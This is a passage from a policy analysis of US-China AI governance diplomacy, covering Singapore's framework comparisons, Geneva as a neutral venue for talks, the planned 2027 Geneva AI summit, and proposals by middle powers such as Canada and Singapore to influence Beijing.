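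A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving each agent a traceable identity, limiting it to the permissions it needs, and keeping humans in charge of it. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published after the Singapore report, contains much the same advice. The dialogue may have influenced the framework, or Chinese policy may have influenced the companion report, which drew on existing Chinese rules, among others. Chinese ministries had also issued their own policy on agents in the month the meeting took place. Both texts could instead have taken the ideas from ordinary engineering practice, since limiting permissions is a very old rule of computer security.

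By November 2026, Singapore's government and CAICT had finished comparing their AI governance frameworks point by point, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and China's premier, Li Qiang, welcomed the comparison. Singapore had already compared its testing framework with the main American one. A company that has met one country's requirements could use these comparisons to see which of the other's it has already met. The comparisons add no new duties, but American and Chinese officials can use them to see where their rules overlap.

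### Geneva as neutral ground

Switzerland hosted the US-China talks of May 2024. Neither delegation had to travel to its rival's capital, which critics at home might have called a concession. But neutral ground seems to matter little when leaders want to talk, since the first round under Trump took place in New York and the presidents have met in each other's countries.

In September 2026, newsletter writer Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with an AI model, called for the talks to resume as quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Bessent and He Lifeng would lead them, and working groups would continue between meetings. A fixed place and timetable would make the dialogue less dependent on summits and trade rounds. Bishop doubted that the politics would allow the plan.

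Meeting in a neutral venue such as Geneva also doesn't ensure that both sides take part fully. China made much more use than the United States of the AI meetings that the UN and its telecommunications agency held there in July 2026. It sent a very large delegation, while the heads of the leading US laboratories stayed away, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. Chinese officials and executives used a side room to promote open-source models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States took part in the UN dialogue only at working level.

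Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

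Neither announcement mentions China or says which governments Switzerland will invite. China will probably be among them, since it attended the earlier summits and the Swiss minister Albert Rösti has said that the Geneva summit will build on them (NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026)). The consultations and smaller events that the organisers are planning before the summit may offer a more useful opening, because Chinese and American testers could work there on a narrow technical question without waiting for their leaders.

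### What limits a host's influence

A mediator that depends on one of the parties has trouble pressing it. The United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a paper by the European think tank ECFR. Most other countries need American chips, American or Chinese models, or both. In June 2026, Washington abruptly restricted exports of Anthropic's leading models, disrupting the work of companies and governments outside the United States, Semafor reported.

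Singapore is finding it harder to stay close to both powers. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and in September 2026 it was considering an invitation to join the China-led WAICO. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to exclude countries from Pax Silica if they signed up to the Chinese framework. It also cited a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials had offered South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for their support. If either report is right, a country could lose chips or investment by offering its services to both sides.

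Each side may also doubt that a host is neutral. Britain reserved a day at Bletchley for the "like-minded", which signalled to China that it was not one of them. Canada has faced doubts from the American side. HeadTopics' *Carney says China's growth a model for Canada at APEC* reports that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, called it "offensive in the extreme" for Prime Minister Mark Carney to threaten to play China off against the United States.

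Hosts also have an incentive to collect signatures, and asking for less is the easiest way to get more. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the Bletchley text for containing no clear steps towards regulation, despite its many supporters. Many of the governments at these meetings also care more about other things than safety. Tanner and colleagues reported that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. A host that takes every government's priorities into account will therefore tend to produce a text about development, which suits Beijing.

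### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers are countries with real influence but far less than the United States or China. The 2025 Singapore Consensus proposed only that competitors share research. In 2026, several politicians and writers wanted middle powers to do more.

At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June, some participants proposed a coalition that would set limits for AI companies independently of Washington and Beijing. One policy adviser there conceded that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the leverage to act alone (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). That same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

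In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models, and Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed them. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, asked for common ground on testing, when extra safeguards should apply, and incident reporting (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister went further at the UN and suggested that the world might need a new institution to manage AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

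In an October article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU pressure AI developers by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Developers would have to pass tests before release and accept independent audits. The countries would then bring agreed red lines to the Geneva summit in 2027.

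Such a rule could affect Chinese companies that sell cloud services abroad, since they would lose paying customers if they refused to comply. It would have less effect on open-weight models, which spread without the developer entering the market. The coalition would also be hard to keep united. Brazil helped to found WAICO, while Japan and the EU belong to Pax Silica, so China and the United States would each have partners in the group that they could ask to weaken the terms.

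Carney made the most direct attempt to influence Beijing. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026 and presented a model for governing AI. The next day, he said countries should, at a minimum, develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents (NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*). The Canadian account of the meeting, reported in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable. The Reuters report in The Business Times' *China-Canada relations more stable, Carney says as he meets Xi* (2026) mentioned food, energy and financial services as areas for closer ties, but not AI.

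Two days later Trump and Xi were in the same city and put their different views on AI regulation to each other directly (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). If Xi now acts on Carney's suggestion about incidents, it will be hard to credit Canada, because Xi and Trump had agreed on their own incident channel in September. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that any of these middle-power proposals had changed a Chinese decision.
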